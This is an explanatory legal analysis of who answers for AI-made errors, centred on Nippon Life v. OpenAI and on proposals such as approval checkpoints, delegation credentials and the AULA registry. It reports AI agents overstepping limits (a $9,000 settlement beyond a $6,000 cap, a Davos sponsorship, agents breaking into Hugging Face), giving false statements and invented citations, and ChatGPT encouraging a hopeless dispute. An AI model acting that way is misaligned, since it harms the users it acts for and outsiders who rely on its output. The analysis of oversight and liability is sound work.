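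By Nippon's count, Dela Torre filed 30 more papers in the closed case. She also sued two other companies, added Nippon to that lawsuit in March 2025, and filed 44 motions and similar papers in it, plus 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a court to accept a fact without proof. One request listed penalties from Japanese regulators that Nippon says never applied to it. In another filing, she demanded medical proof that Nippon's lawyer had been in an accident, although the judge had already granted the lawyer extra time.

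One request cited Carr v. Gateway, supposedly a 2013 decision of a South Carolina federal court. The volume and page in the citation lead to a Tennessee case about overtime pay. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about Carr, it summarised the decision and gave the same citation. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a real Carr v. Gateway in 2011, also about an arbitration clause, so ChatGPT may have garbled that case.

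Nippon's inference that ChatGPT wrote the filings is based partly on their phrasing and layout, including a scales-of-justice icon that also appears in ChatGPT's answers. The inference is reasonable, since Dela Torre has called ChatGPT a tool designed for litigants like her. But her conversations with ChatGPT would be much better evidence of what she told it and which ideas were her own.

Nippon asks for $300,000, roughly what it says the filings cost it, and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants orders that would stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre with legal matters and from practising law in Illinois.

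| Claim | What Nippon has to show | Where the claim is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew of a valid contract and intentionally, without justification, induced a breach that caused a loss | OpenAI's knowledge and intention |
| Abuse of process | Someone misused a legal procedure for an ulterior purpose, and OpenAI knowingly helped | The purpose was Dela Torre's |
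| Unauthorised practice of law | OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence | Whether the law Nippon chose covers a program or its developer |

### Can a company intend what its model wrote?

On 18 May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a commentary by Zeller, a security company's general counsel. On such a motion, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

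OpenAI argued that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill", according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). It said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judge in her own cases had to decide whether her arguments were proper. According to RTÉ, OpenAI added that annoyance at defending a self-represented lawsuit is no reason to make a software company pay.

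Nippon's own account helps OpenAI. In it, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement before she consulted ChatGPT about it, so it is hard to say that ChatGPT gave her the idea. Nippon names no OpenAI employee who knew of the settlement, and it attributes the abuse of process to Dela Torre's anger at her insurer, a motive OpenAI had no reason to share. The Supreme Court's decision in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) also favours OpenAI, although it concerned a federal terrorism law. The Court held that a company does not aid wrongdoing merely by offering the public a service that wrongdoers also use.

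Nippon's best reply is that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT. As Kalish explains, Nippon argues that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool and that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. As a motive, the complaint alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking so that it could collect their data for training, and that encouraging her dispute kept her talking.

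This is a more serious argument than the claim that a chatbot has a mind. If a company trains a model to agree with its users, it can foresee that some of them will press hopeless cases. But interference with a contract requires the company to want a user to break a settlement, not just to want to keep users engaged. Nippon relies on MDY v. Blizzard, a 2010 case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, against the game's terms. Its maker designed it for that one purpose, whereas ChatGPT has many lawful uses. Even in MDY, the appeal court only sent the interference claim back for trial.

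Nippon also cites Gervais and Nay, who tested whether AI agents behave in ways that would lead a court to infer intention in a person. In their first experiment, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system while the researchers sabotaged the work with missing software, file permission errors and corrupted settings. Over 50 trials, the agent changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but never switched to a different goal. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached agreement every time, and they invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that nobody had given them.

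OpenAI answered that persistence is not enough and that the question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome. That is a poor test, because courts routinely infer what people and companies intended from what they did. A better answer is that the experiments don't support the conclusion Nippon needs, because an agent that sticks to a goal through every obstacle is sticking to its user's goal, and here the user was Dela Torre. Gervais and Nay also want courts to attribute an AI system's conduct to the humans behind it. They acknowledge that the experiments are limited, because they took place in controlled settings and an AI coding agent designed and ran them with little human steering.

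Gervais and Nay list five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how much initiative it took
- whether it persisted towards a goal
- whether its design induced people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting was.

Nippon's case is strongest on reliance, because ChatGPT gave a confident judgment in response to a personal question about trust in a lawyer. It is weakest on initiative, because ChatGPT wrote when Dela Torre asked and she filed the results.

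After OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in 2026, the company described them as "hyperfocused" on their goal and "going to extreme lengths" to reach it. Nippon later told the judge that this description contradicts the picture of a program that merely predicts the next word. It does weaken that picture, but engineers also say that a chess program "wants" to take a queen, and describing software this way is not an admission of what a company intended in a different product.

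Under the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin favour, a court would ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, whatever it intended. But Nippon did not plead negligence, and California's ban on blaming the AI would not supply a claim, because it only removes a defence.

A German court took a more direct route in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected the defence that users can check them. That reasoning would not carry over easily to Dela Torre's case, because Google publishes its summaries under its own name, while Dela Torre adopted ChatGPT's drafts as her own by filing them.

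The judge in Chicago had not ruled on OpenAI's motion by 9 October 2026.

### Two Illinois laws on practising without a licence

The third claim does not depend on what OpenAI intended. Kalish explains that Illinois has two laws on the subject. The Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, forbids any "person" to practise law without a licence. The Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917 bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. Nippon relied only on the Attorney Act.

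OpenAI can argue that legislators wrote the Attorney Act for people who act as lawyers, and that ChatGPT is a program. The 1917 law is plainly about companies, so a court would ask whether OpenAI supplies legal services through its product. OpenAI could still reply that it sells software, not services, but pointing out that ChatGPT is not human would not help. Unless Nippon also invokes the 1917 law, it could lose this claim without any court deciding whether an AI company may give legal advice.

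Courts have had to separate legal publishing from legal practice before. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, because its author gave no advice to any particular reader. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that selling the program Quicken Family Lawyer was practising law, partly because the program adapted its documents to the user's answers. The Texas legislature promptly changed the law to permit such software if it carries a clear notice that it does not replace a lawyer.

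ChatGPT goes much further than either. Pierga (*GPT, Esquire*, 2026) applies a Minnesota test under which a lawyer-client relationship arises when someone receives legal advice that a reasonable person would rely on. She concludes that a human who did what ChatGPT did for Dela Torre would probably have been practising law. Kalish thinks a case against a friend who gave the same help would be open and shut.

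Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for calling ChatGPT both a useful legal aid and a mere predictor of words. The descriptions are compatible, since a tool can help a litigant without understanding the law, as a book of forms does. OpenAI's difficulty is that ChatGPT, unlike a book of forms, can tell a user that their own lawyer is manipulating them.

Licensing laws mainly protect clients from incompetent advisers, and Nippon was the opponent, so a judge could easily decide that Dela Torre, or the state, is the proper party to complain.

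### DoNotPay and New York's chatbot bill

The Federal Trade Commission avoided the question of what counts as practising law in its case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC announced the case in September 2024 and made the order final in early 2025. It alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order bars it from claiming that its service performs like a human lawyer unless it has evidence.

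Advertising law is easier to apply than licensing law, because a regulator only has to compare the promise with the product. But it protects customers who believed the promise, and a company can avoid it by promising less. It would do little for an opponent such as Nippon. A law firm that sued DoNotPay in another Illinois federal court lost in 2023 because it could not show that the company's claims had injured it, though Nippon could at least cite its legal bills.

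A bill introduced in the New York Senate in 2025, S7263, would make chatbot operators liable more directly. It would bar them from letting a chatbot give substantive advice, in law or several other professions, that would amount to unlicensed practice if a human gave it. Users could sue for their actual losses, even if the operator had told them they were talking to a machine. The bill exempts developers that only license their technology to an operator, so OpenAI would be an operator when it runs ChatGPT itself, but not when another firm builds a legal assistant on its model.

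### The case against strict licensing

Such rules could leave people with no help at all. David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told Law360 (*ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, 2026) that licensing is meant to keep legal services good but also restricts access and can prop up lawyers' earnings. People without lawyers often face a bank, a corporate landlord or the government. He thinks policymakers should consider that an imperfect tool may be the only way someone can get through a case.

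Many of these people could not have paid for a lawyer, so the relevant comparison is between ChatGPT and no advice. Self-represented litigants filed half of all new cases in the federal appeal courts in 2025, according to Pierga. Some courts already offer their own chatbots. Alaska's courts worked with the company LawDroid on one for people without lawyers, and a federal court in northern New York has a virtual assistant that guides users through its procedures. A strict ban could also push people from well-known products to obscure ones that nobody can sue.

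Dela Torre's case illustrates this argument poorly. She had a lawyer who answered her within four days, and the answer was correct on the judge's view of the settlement. Her use of ChatGPT cost Nippon a great deal, and opponents who are not insurers would find such costs much harder to afford. But judges can already restrain a litigant who floods a court, for example by requiring permission before any new filing. They can do this to the few people who abuse the process without taking the tool away from everyone else.

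It seems more sensible to let AI systems help with legal work but require their developers to take care over how the systems do it. Product liability law might provide such a rule.

### Treating the AI as a defective product

Eran Kahana, a lawyer who specialises in AI, argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) that Nippon chose the wrong claims and should have alleged a design defect. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm. Kahana thinks OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to refuse to give tailored legal conclusions, with no way for users to override the refusal. He also thinks ChatGPT should have recorded how it reached its answers and told users what it did not know about their court and their case.

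The argument has three advantages. A court would not have to decide whether software can practise law or intend anything. A ruling about the design would also apply to every user, whereas a ruling about one conversation could lead to separate lawsuits over all the others. And a manufacturer generally can't escape responsibility for a dangerous design by printing a warning, so OpenAI's terms of service would protect it less.

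Kahana misreads parts of the case, though. Kahana writes that the interference and abuse-of-process claims require only foreseeable harm, but the interference test that Nippon itself quotes requires intentional inducement. Kahana also says that OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT's bar exam result led Dela Torre to trust the chatbot. Nippon mentions the result, a score of 297, but does not allege that it influenced her.

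The alternative design, a chatbot that refuses to give any tailored legal conclusion, would have refused Dela Torre, but also a tenant with a good defence to an eviction. A more modest design would have told her that courts rarely reopen a case dismissed with prejudice and that her lawyer's explanation was probably right. That advice would have been useful, but the stricter design would have blocked it because it is also a tailored legal conclusion.

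The biggest obstacle is that American product liability law mostly covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product, and Nippon lost only money. Illinois has followed this rule since Moorman v. National Tank (1982), with some exceptions, such as one for businesses that negligently supply false information to guide other people's business dealings. Judges have been more willing to apply product law to AI when someone was hurt. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a Florida federal judge let claims proceed over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. Gervais and Nay stress that the judge looked at the company's design choices without asking whether the chatbot had a mind.

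The European Union has written a similar limit into its revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products that companies put on the market after that date. Software, including AI, counts as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume that the product was defective.

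The directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

Only human beings can claim under the directive, so Nippon could not. Money lost through a failed lawsuit or a bad contract is pure economic loss, which does not by itself trigger liability according to the directive's preamble, so the repair firm's owner could not use the directive to recover the extra $3,000. A customer injured by an uninspected machine might have a claim if they could show that a defect in the AI agent caused the injury. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in other AI cases, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. People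 with purely financial losses therefore have to rely on each country's law of contract and negligence.

### Dividing the fault from the log

These approaches mostly ask whether the developer is liable at all. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes dividing the fault between developer and user by reading the interaction log, the timestamped record of the user's instructions and the agent's steps.

Yao's main example comes from a New York Times report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

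A court following Yao would pick out the step that caused the harm and put four questions to the log:

1. Did the user set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
3. Was the harmful step within the permissions the user had granted?
4. Was it a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or has legal consequences, and did the agent take it without asking?

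The sponsorship was a way to get Heyneman to Davos, so he and the agent still had the same goal. Yao compares him to a client who hires an independent contractor. Because the contractor decides how to achieve the result the client wants, the client is generally not liable for wrongs the contractor commits while doing the work. Fault would fall mainly on whoever supplied an agent that could promise large sums without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly let the agent make whatever contracts it chose, he would share the blame.

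Yao treats an agent that drifts to a goal nobody gave it like an employee on a frolic, who has left the employer's business to pursue their own. Under this approach, the user is no longer liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. When the AI advises and a human acts, as when a lawyer files a brief citing cases the AI invented, liability depends on how the software presented the AI's output. A developer whose software presented invented cases as if it had retrieved them from a database could be liable for negligent misrepresentation. A lawyer who ignored a clear label saying that nobody had verified the cases would bear most of the blame.

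The framework suits the Nippon case better than Nippon's own claims do. The log would show whether ChatGPT warned Dela Torre that her case was closed, and whether it proposed the many motions or merely wrote them. One weakness is that the contractor rule, which protects a client from paying for the contractor's wrongs, such as carelessness, does not cancel contracts made in the client's name. The Davos organisers could still argue that the sponsorship bound Heyneman under the ordinary rules for electronic agents. If they succeeded, Yao's analysis would only help him recover the money from the supplier. DeMott's view that a program cannot go on a frolic also counts against the framework.

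The company most likely to face a claim usually controls the log. Yao would let courts hold missing or selective records against that company, which is a good answer as long as the user can afford to sue. Yao concedes that nobody has tested the framework against decided cases. Yao also concedes that users may get used to clicking through confirmation requests. A developer could exploit this habit by asking for approval of everything, since each careless click would move fault to the user.

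The framework would probably split the $3,000 between the repair firm and the AI agent's supplier. The settlement served the owner's goal but broke the owner's limit, and the supplier should have made the agent ask before accepting it. But the owner had left the agent to run the firm's email unsupervised.

### What the terms of service decide

The owner would still have to get past the contract with the supplier. Companies revise these terms often. In late 2025, the consumer terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the general terms of Thomson Reuters, which sells Westlaw and CoCounsel, compared as follows:

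| | Who answers for the output | Most the company will pay | Legal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The user, who must check it | The last 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | No tailored advice without a licensed professional's involvement |
| Anthropic | The user, who must check it | The last six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Businesses giving consumers legal guidance must have a qualified professional review it and must disclose the use of AI |
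| Thomson Reuters | The customer, including for decisions based on it | About a year's fees for the product | The company does not give legal advice |

An owner paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, whatever a court concluded from the log. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such caps, for example when a company caused the harm deliberately or when consumer law forbids the cap, but they would rarely do so for an ordinary mistake over a settlement.

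In the best-known promises that protect users, OpenAI and Anthropic agree to defend business customers against claims that the models' output infringes copyright, but not against a sanction for a false filing. OpenAI's terms also require a business, but not an individual consumer, to reimburse OpenAI if an outsider sues over the business's use of the service. If the repair firm's customer won damages from OpenAI, OpenAI could try to collect them from the firm's owner.

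The ban on tailored legal advice is part of the Nippon dispute. Nippon says that OpenAI had no such ban until 29 October 2025, after most of the events in the case, and treats the delay as a sign of complicity. Kahana dates the change to October 2024. OpenAI's earlier policies restricted such advice in rules for developers who build on its models, but not for people using ChatGPT for their own cases. The later ban doesn't fit those people well either. Dela Torre was not advising anyone else, and the ban would not have stopped ChatGPT from drafting her motions unless OpenAI had also changed how ChatGPT behaves.

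None of these terms can limit what Nippon recovers, because a contract generally binds only the people who made it. Terms can still affect outsiders as evidence. In February 2026 a New York federal judge, Jed Rakoff, held that prosecutors could see documents a criminal defendant had made with the consumer version of Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, including the government. The policy helped the prosecutors although they had never agreed to it. On the same day, a Michigan judge protected a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT materials, reasoning that she was acting as her own lawyer and had not disclosed them to her opponent.

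The repair firm's customer is in Nippon's position. No cap applies to the customer's claim, but the customer would have to show that the supplier owed a duty to someone who never used its product. The owner can more easily show that the supplier owed them something, but has usually agreed in advance to cap damages at almost nothing.

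## How would proposals to name an accountable human work?

The repair firm's customer knows whom to sue, because the AI agent wrote from the firm's own email address. Other people may not know who runs the agent that harmed them, or may find only a supplier that denies owing them anything. Some governments, lawyers and technology companies therefore want an accountable human, a person named in advance who must answer for what an AI agent does. Their proposals differ mainly in where the name goes, which could be an organisation's own records, a regulator's files, a digital credential that the agent carries, a public registry, an insurance policy or a lawyer's certificate.

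### Assigning duties inside an organisation

Singapore launched a guide for organisations that use AI agents in January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, knew of no other formal framework devoted to such agents. The current version is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. IMDA starts from the position that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It then suggests how to divide the work:

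- leaders, such as directors, decide what the agents may be used for and how problems reach them
- product teams design, test and monitor the agents
- cybersecurity teams set basic protections and look for weaknesses
- users follow the rules, attend training and report faults.

Under the framework, each agent should also have its own identity in a central list, tied to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". The name beside an agent could therefore be a department or another program, which an injured outsider cannot question or prosecute. Outsiders also have no right to see the list. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), MDDI's launch notice, describes the framework as guidance, so it sets no penalty for an organisation that names nobody.

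IMDA's more practical proposal is that agents should stop for human approval before doing anything that is irreversible or may create liability, such as making a payment or sending a communication. If the approver is unreachable, the agent should not act. Dayos, a software company whose practice IMDA describes, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review the request. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and does not touch the riskiest 10%. Filing a court paper would rank near the top for risk on the same test.

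The framework suits large organisations better than small ones. In the repair firm, the owner would have to act as leader, product team, cybersecurity team and user. The approval checkpoints could still help, but an owner who has to approve every email saves much less time.

### The UK's named senior managers

Britain's rules for financial firms have more force, because firms must submit the name to a regulator. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes the Senior Managers Regime, under which a firm gives named senior managers responsibility for key areas of its business and applies to the FCA to approve them. A Statement of Responsibilities sets out what each manager answers for. The manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in that area. The FCA can fine or ban a manager who fails to do so, but it has to prove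 the failure.

The rules also cover gaps in the role. Since April 2026 the FCA has given firms 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, who can do the job until the regulator decides.

The regime already covers what regulated firms do with AI. Mills compares five levels of autonomy and finds that the regime works well while AI acts as a tool, a collaborator or an adviser. Oversight becomes harder when AI prepares actions for a human to authorise. If the AI acts continuously within set limits and a human only monitors it, the named manager is still accountable, but the firm will probably struggle to prove that anyone had meaningful control. No firm that responded to the review wanted a different model of accountability. Mills recommends explaining how the regime applies to AI, and A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, also expects clarification but no change to the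 regime.

Managers mostly want to know which steps count as reasonable. Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA for guidance on this by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, objected in Investment Week that the examples shed little light on what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Six days later, the FCA set out its expectations of firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Professional Adviser reported this as a reminder that obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (*FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). That reminder alone does not settle how many of an agent's decisions a manager has to check.

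The regime also covers only regulated finance. Mills reports that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, although few realise that the formal routes to compensation will not apply. No senior manager answers to the FCA for that advice. Extending the regime to every business that uses an AI agent would close part of this gap, but for a sole trader like the repair firm's owner, it would only add a form confirming that they are responsible for their own firm.

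### A delegation from user to agent to sub-agent

IMDA's list of agents stays inside one organisation, so a customer or court dealing with an outside agent needs something else to check. This could be an agent identifier, which is a unique name or number for a particular AI agent, or a delegation credential, which is a digital statement of who authorised the agent, for what and until when.

The person giving the authority signs the credential with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that the keys and tokens agents use today establish only that an agent may connect to a system and what it can technically do there, not the limits of its legal authority.

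Suppose the repair firm's owner had used credentials for the settlement, and the AI agent had started a second one, a sub-agent, to handle the emails:

1. A bank or government identity service confirms who the owner is and links that identity to the owner's key.
2. The owner signs a credential that allows the AI agent to settle this one lawsuit for up to $6,000 until Friday.
3. The AI agent signs a narrower credential for the sub-agent, with a limit of $5,000 and a deadline of Thursday.
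4. The sub-agent sends the customer an offer with both credentials attached.
5. The customer's software checks the signatures, the deadlines and the limits, and whether the owner has revoked either credential.
6. The customer refuses the offer if any check fails.

In the example, the sub-agent gets a new credential with less authority instead of a copy of the agent's own. Each credential can narrow the authority above it but never widen it, and if the owner revokes theirs, the sub-agent's stops working too. IMDA recommends that, by default, agents be unable to transfer their authority. It also notes that current systems work poorly when agents start sub-agents, because they are usually built for a single user.

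The credential would solve the owner's problem with the hidden $6,000 limit, because a customer who had received it could hardly claim to believe the agent had authority to pay more. But an owner who typed $60,000 by mistake would be in trouble. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether the credential counts as the principal's own representation to the outsider, which is the basis of apparent authority. It probably should, because the principal signed it.

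The credential would also weaken the owner's bargaining position by showing the customer the most the owner would pay. A trusted service could keep the limit secret and confirm only whether a proposed figure was within it. The customer could still find the limit by proposing one figure after another, unless the service allowed only one or two attempts.

Privacy is a wider concern, because a credential that names the user lets every website the agent visits build a record of that person. The agent could carry a pseudonym instead, with an identity service that would reveal the user's name only on a court's order, but that service would then hold the sensitive records.

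An agent without a credential can still act if the other side accepts it. Some banks already block outside agents from customer accounts. Blycha and colleagues quote a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who said this was because there were "no agreed standards yet for how a bank verifies an agent". But a repair firm's customer reading email on a phone probably wouldn't check anything.

### Payment mandates

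A payment mandate is a delegation credential for spending money. In Mills's example, a traveller asks an AI agent to book a standard fare from London to Cardiff that evening. A mandate would record those instructions, perhaps with a maximum price, and the payment company could refuse any payment outside them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses an "intent mandate" to record what the shopper wants and a "cart mandate" to record the exact goods and price.

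IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which expense claims are eligible and how much the agent may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and records the attempt. The agent never sees salaries or bank account numbers, so it cannot leak them. This is one of the better answers to the privacy problem among these proposals, although it works partly because payroll follows the same rules every month.

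Mandates would also make card disputes easier to resolve by giving merchants the proof of authorisation that an AI agent's purchase now lacks. But shoppers would find it harder to reverse a purchase that was within the mandate's limits but was not what they meant.

An agent can stay within its mandate and still make an unwise or unlawful payment. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports an example from the firm Gamma Law, in which an agent told to reduce transaction costs routes a payment through an intermediary that creates regulatory problems.

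Mills wants the FCA to lead work on a common framework for such agents, covering identity, mandates and liability. Mills prefers to build the standards into Open Finance, a programme for sharing customers' financial data, but warns that AI agents may spread before that programme matures.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues published a more ambitious design in November 2026, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. They argue that the law must be able to answer six questions about every act of an AI agent. The repair firm's settlement shows what the questions ask:

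| Question | Answer for the $9,000 settlement |
|---|---|
| Who is the legal person for whom the agent acts? | The owner |
| Did that person have authority for the act, and did the agent receive it? | The owner could agree to any sum, but authorised the agent only up to $6,000 |
| Does that person have the legal capacity to act? | Yes, if the owner is an adult |
| What rights and obligations follow? | The owner owes $9,000 and the customer must drop the lawsuit |
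| Can anyone enforce them, and how? | Probably, by suing on the settlement |
| Who is liable for any loss, and for how much? | Probably the owner, for the extra $3,000 |

Ordinary law can answer all six questions for the repair firm, though perhaps only after another lawsuit. Blycha and colleagues want the answers available at the moment the agent acts. Simplified, their design works as follows:

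1. The owner registers the AI agent in an independent registry, which links the agent to the owner without publishing the owner's name.
2. The owner attaches legal instruments to the registration, such as a contract or a spending limit. Each is written both in ordinary language and in code.
3. Before the agent does something the instruments cover, a program called a legal interlock checks the act against them. It allows the act, denies it, escalates it to a person or forwards it for a decision elsewhere.
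4. The system records the result, and the owner can change or revoke the agent's authority.

An agent that starts a sub-agent must register it before the sub-agent acts, so the same person stays responsible for both.

The main example involves Alice, the payments agent of a bank, and Bob, the treasury agent of one of its corporate customers. At present, the two can exchange instructions and move money, but the credit agreement and each agent's limits are in documents that neither agent can read. Under AULA, each agent's interlock would apply the same version of the credit agreement, and both companies would have evidence of what happened. The design is most convincing in this case, because two companies with many automatic payments have the money to set it up and a reason to agree on terms.

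The legal gap may be narrower than Blycha and colleagues suggest. They cite Anthropic's November 2026 warning to investors that it is "unclear whether, and under what circumstances" an agent's actions bind its user. But companies have a reason to disclose every unsettled risk to investors, and US law already starts from the rule that a person is bound by what their program does. The uncertainty concerns mistakes, broken instructions and disputes that involve several companies' agents.

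Nobody has yet shown that AULA reduces harm. Simulations on a supercomputer were under way when the paper appeared. A legal standard such as "reasonable inquiry" will also be much harder to turn into code than a spending limit. AULA allows software to interpret such terms, but that software could make mistakes.

Some agents would remain outside the system, because anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it without registering. Blycha and colleagues accept that the system could affect such an agent only when a registered participant refused to deal with it. A court's filing system could refuse unregistered agents, but a litigant could upload the agent's document by hand.

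Agents run from abroad raise a similar problem. Blycha and colleagues expect each country to keep a registry for the people and companies based there. Operators could choose a country with a lax registry, as some shipowners register their ships in countries with lenient rules. Blycha and colleagues also acknowledge that the reduction in harm depends on how many participants register.

Privacy and cost depend on who runs the system. The public entry hides the owner's name, but the full records could show every negotiation and filing the agent attempted. Blycha and colleagues do not want the companies that build AI agents to run the system, because they would have a conflict of interest. The repair firm's owner could not set up such a system alone. A supplier could build it into the product, but the owner would still have to write down the limits.

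### Putting money or a licence behind the name

A registered owner who has no money cannot compensate anyone. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, whose work Blycha and colleagues cite, describe two ways to provide accountability: tying each agent to a legally responsible human, or making the agent a legal person with assets that can pay a judgment. Under the first approach, compulsory insurance would provide money for compensation.

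In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for some robots, along with registration and a compensation fund. In 2020 it proposed requiring operators of high-risk AI to insure themselves, and capping compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for certain other losses. The European Commission did not include compulsory insurance in the AI liability directive that it proposed and later withdrew.

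Under a rule like this, the policy would name the operator and the insurer would pay the victim. Running an agent without a policy would be an offence, as driving without insurance usually is. Insurers would have reason to ask what limits an agent had and charge more if it had none. But they need records of past losses to set a price, and AI agents are new and change quickly. A small user might face a high premium or get no offer at all. A user could also ignore the rule by running an open-weight model at home, where an uninsured agent is much harder to notice than an uninsured car.

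With a bond, a company called a surety promises to pay up to a fixed amount if the named person does not, and can then recover the money from that person. California requires notaries to have a $15,000 bond. New York courts can order plaintiffs who live outside the state to provide security for the other side's costs, unless the court has allowed them to proceed as poor persons. The same approach could help against agents run from abroad, because the money would be within the court's reach. The difficulty is setting the amount. Nippon Life puts the cost of answering one litigant's ChatGPT filings at about $300,000. A $15,000 bond would have covered 5% of that, but a $300,000 bond would keep most people out of court.

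The named human could instead be a licensed professional, whose career would be at stake. A lawyer could certify each paper that an AI agent prepares, or certify the agent itself after testing it. In England, solicitors are already accountable for Garfield Law's AI platform. If no lawyer vouched for the agent, a court could refuse its papers, or a regulator could treat its supplier as practising law without a licence.

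Requiring a lawyer's certificate would give courts someone to discipline, but many people use AI because they cannot afford a lawyer. A lawyer who certified thousands of papers cheaply would have little time to read them. Courts would also have to attach consequences to the certificate, since the Pennsylvania local counsel who filed a brief containing AI errors under his own credentials did not have to pay anything. Court rules that require filers to verify their own citations cost much less.

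### The repair firm's three errors

The table shows what would have happened if the repair firm had used each of these proposals on its own. "Traced" means the error would still have happened, but a reliable record would have connected it to the owner.

| Proposal | Two invented cases | $9,000 settlement | False inspection statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval checkpoints, as in Singapore's framework | Traced, unless the owner looks up the cases | Stopped, if the owner reads the figure | Stopped, if the owner reads the form |
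| Signed delegation credential | Traced | Stopped, if the customer checks the credential | Traced |
| AULA | Traced, unless the instruments require a citation check | Stopped, if the interlock controls the firm's email | Traced, unless the instruments require proof of inspection |
| Lawyer who vouches for court papers | Stopped, if the lawyer looks up the cases | Missed | Missed |

The credential and AULA work best for the settlement, because the agent exceeded a limit that software can check. The other two errors were false statements in documents that the owner had, in effect, told the agent to complete. A credential for "renew the trade licence" would still be valid if the form contained a false statement.

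Tracing adds little for this firm, because the court, the customer and the licensing office already know who the owner is. It would help more against someone who ran many agents under invented names. A record of exactly what the owner authorised could still help show that the owner was careless but did not intend to lie.

Approval checkpoints would weaken the owner's defence that they never saw the licence form. An owner who reads the statement about the inspection knows that it is false, so they must either correct it or take responsibility for the lie by approving it. Responsibility is harder to judge when an owner clicks "approve" without reading, as it is for the lawyer who signed the trademark declaration.

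Compulsory insurance would not directly prevent any of the errors. It might compensate a customer injured by the uninspected machine, which matters if the owner has no money. But policies commonly exclude fines and court sanctions, and an insurer might refuse to cover the extra $3,000 by treating the settlement as an ordinary business debt.

For the inspection statement, the licensing office could do more than any of these proposals by asking for the inspector's certificate number and checking it against the inspector's records. If the agent invented a number, the office's software would find no match, and nobody would have to work out what the owner knew.

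## Does putting a named human in charge prevent errors?

Naming an accountable human can serve two aims. One is to give courts someone to fine and injured people someone to sue. The other is to reduce false filings, bad contracts and untrue statements. A rule can fully achieve the first aim and do nothing for the second. If the repair firm's owner must answer for whatever the AI agent files, the court can sanction the owner even if the owner never reads the filings. A measure can also reduce errors without making anyone accountable, as when a licensing office checks an inspector's certificate number.

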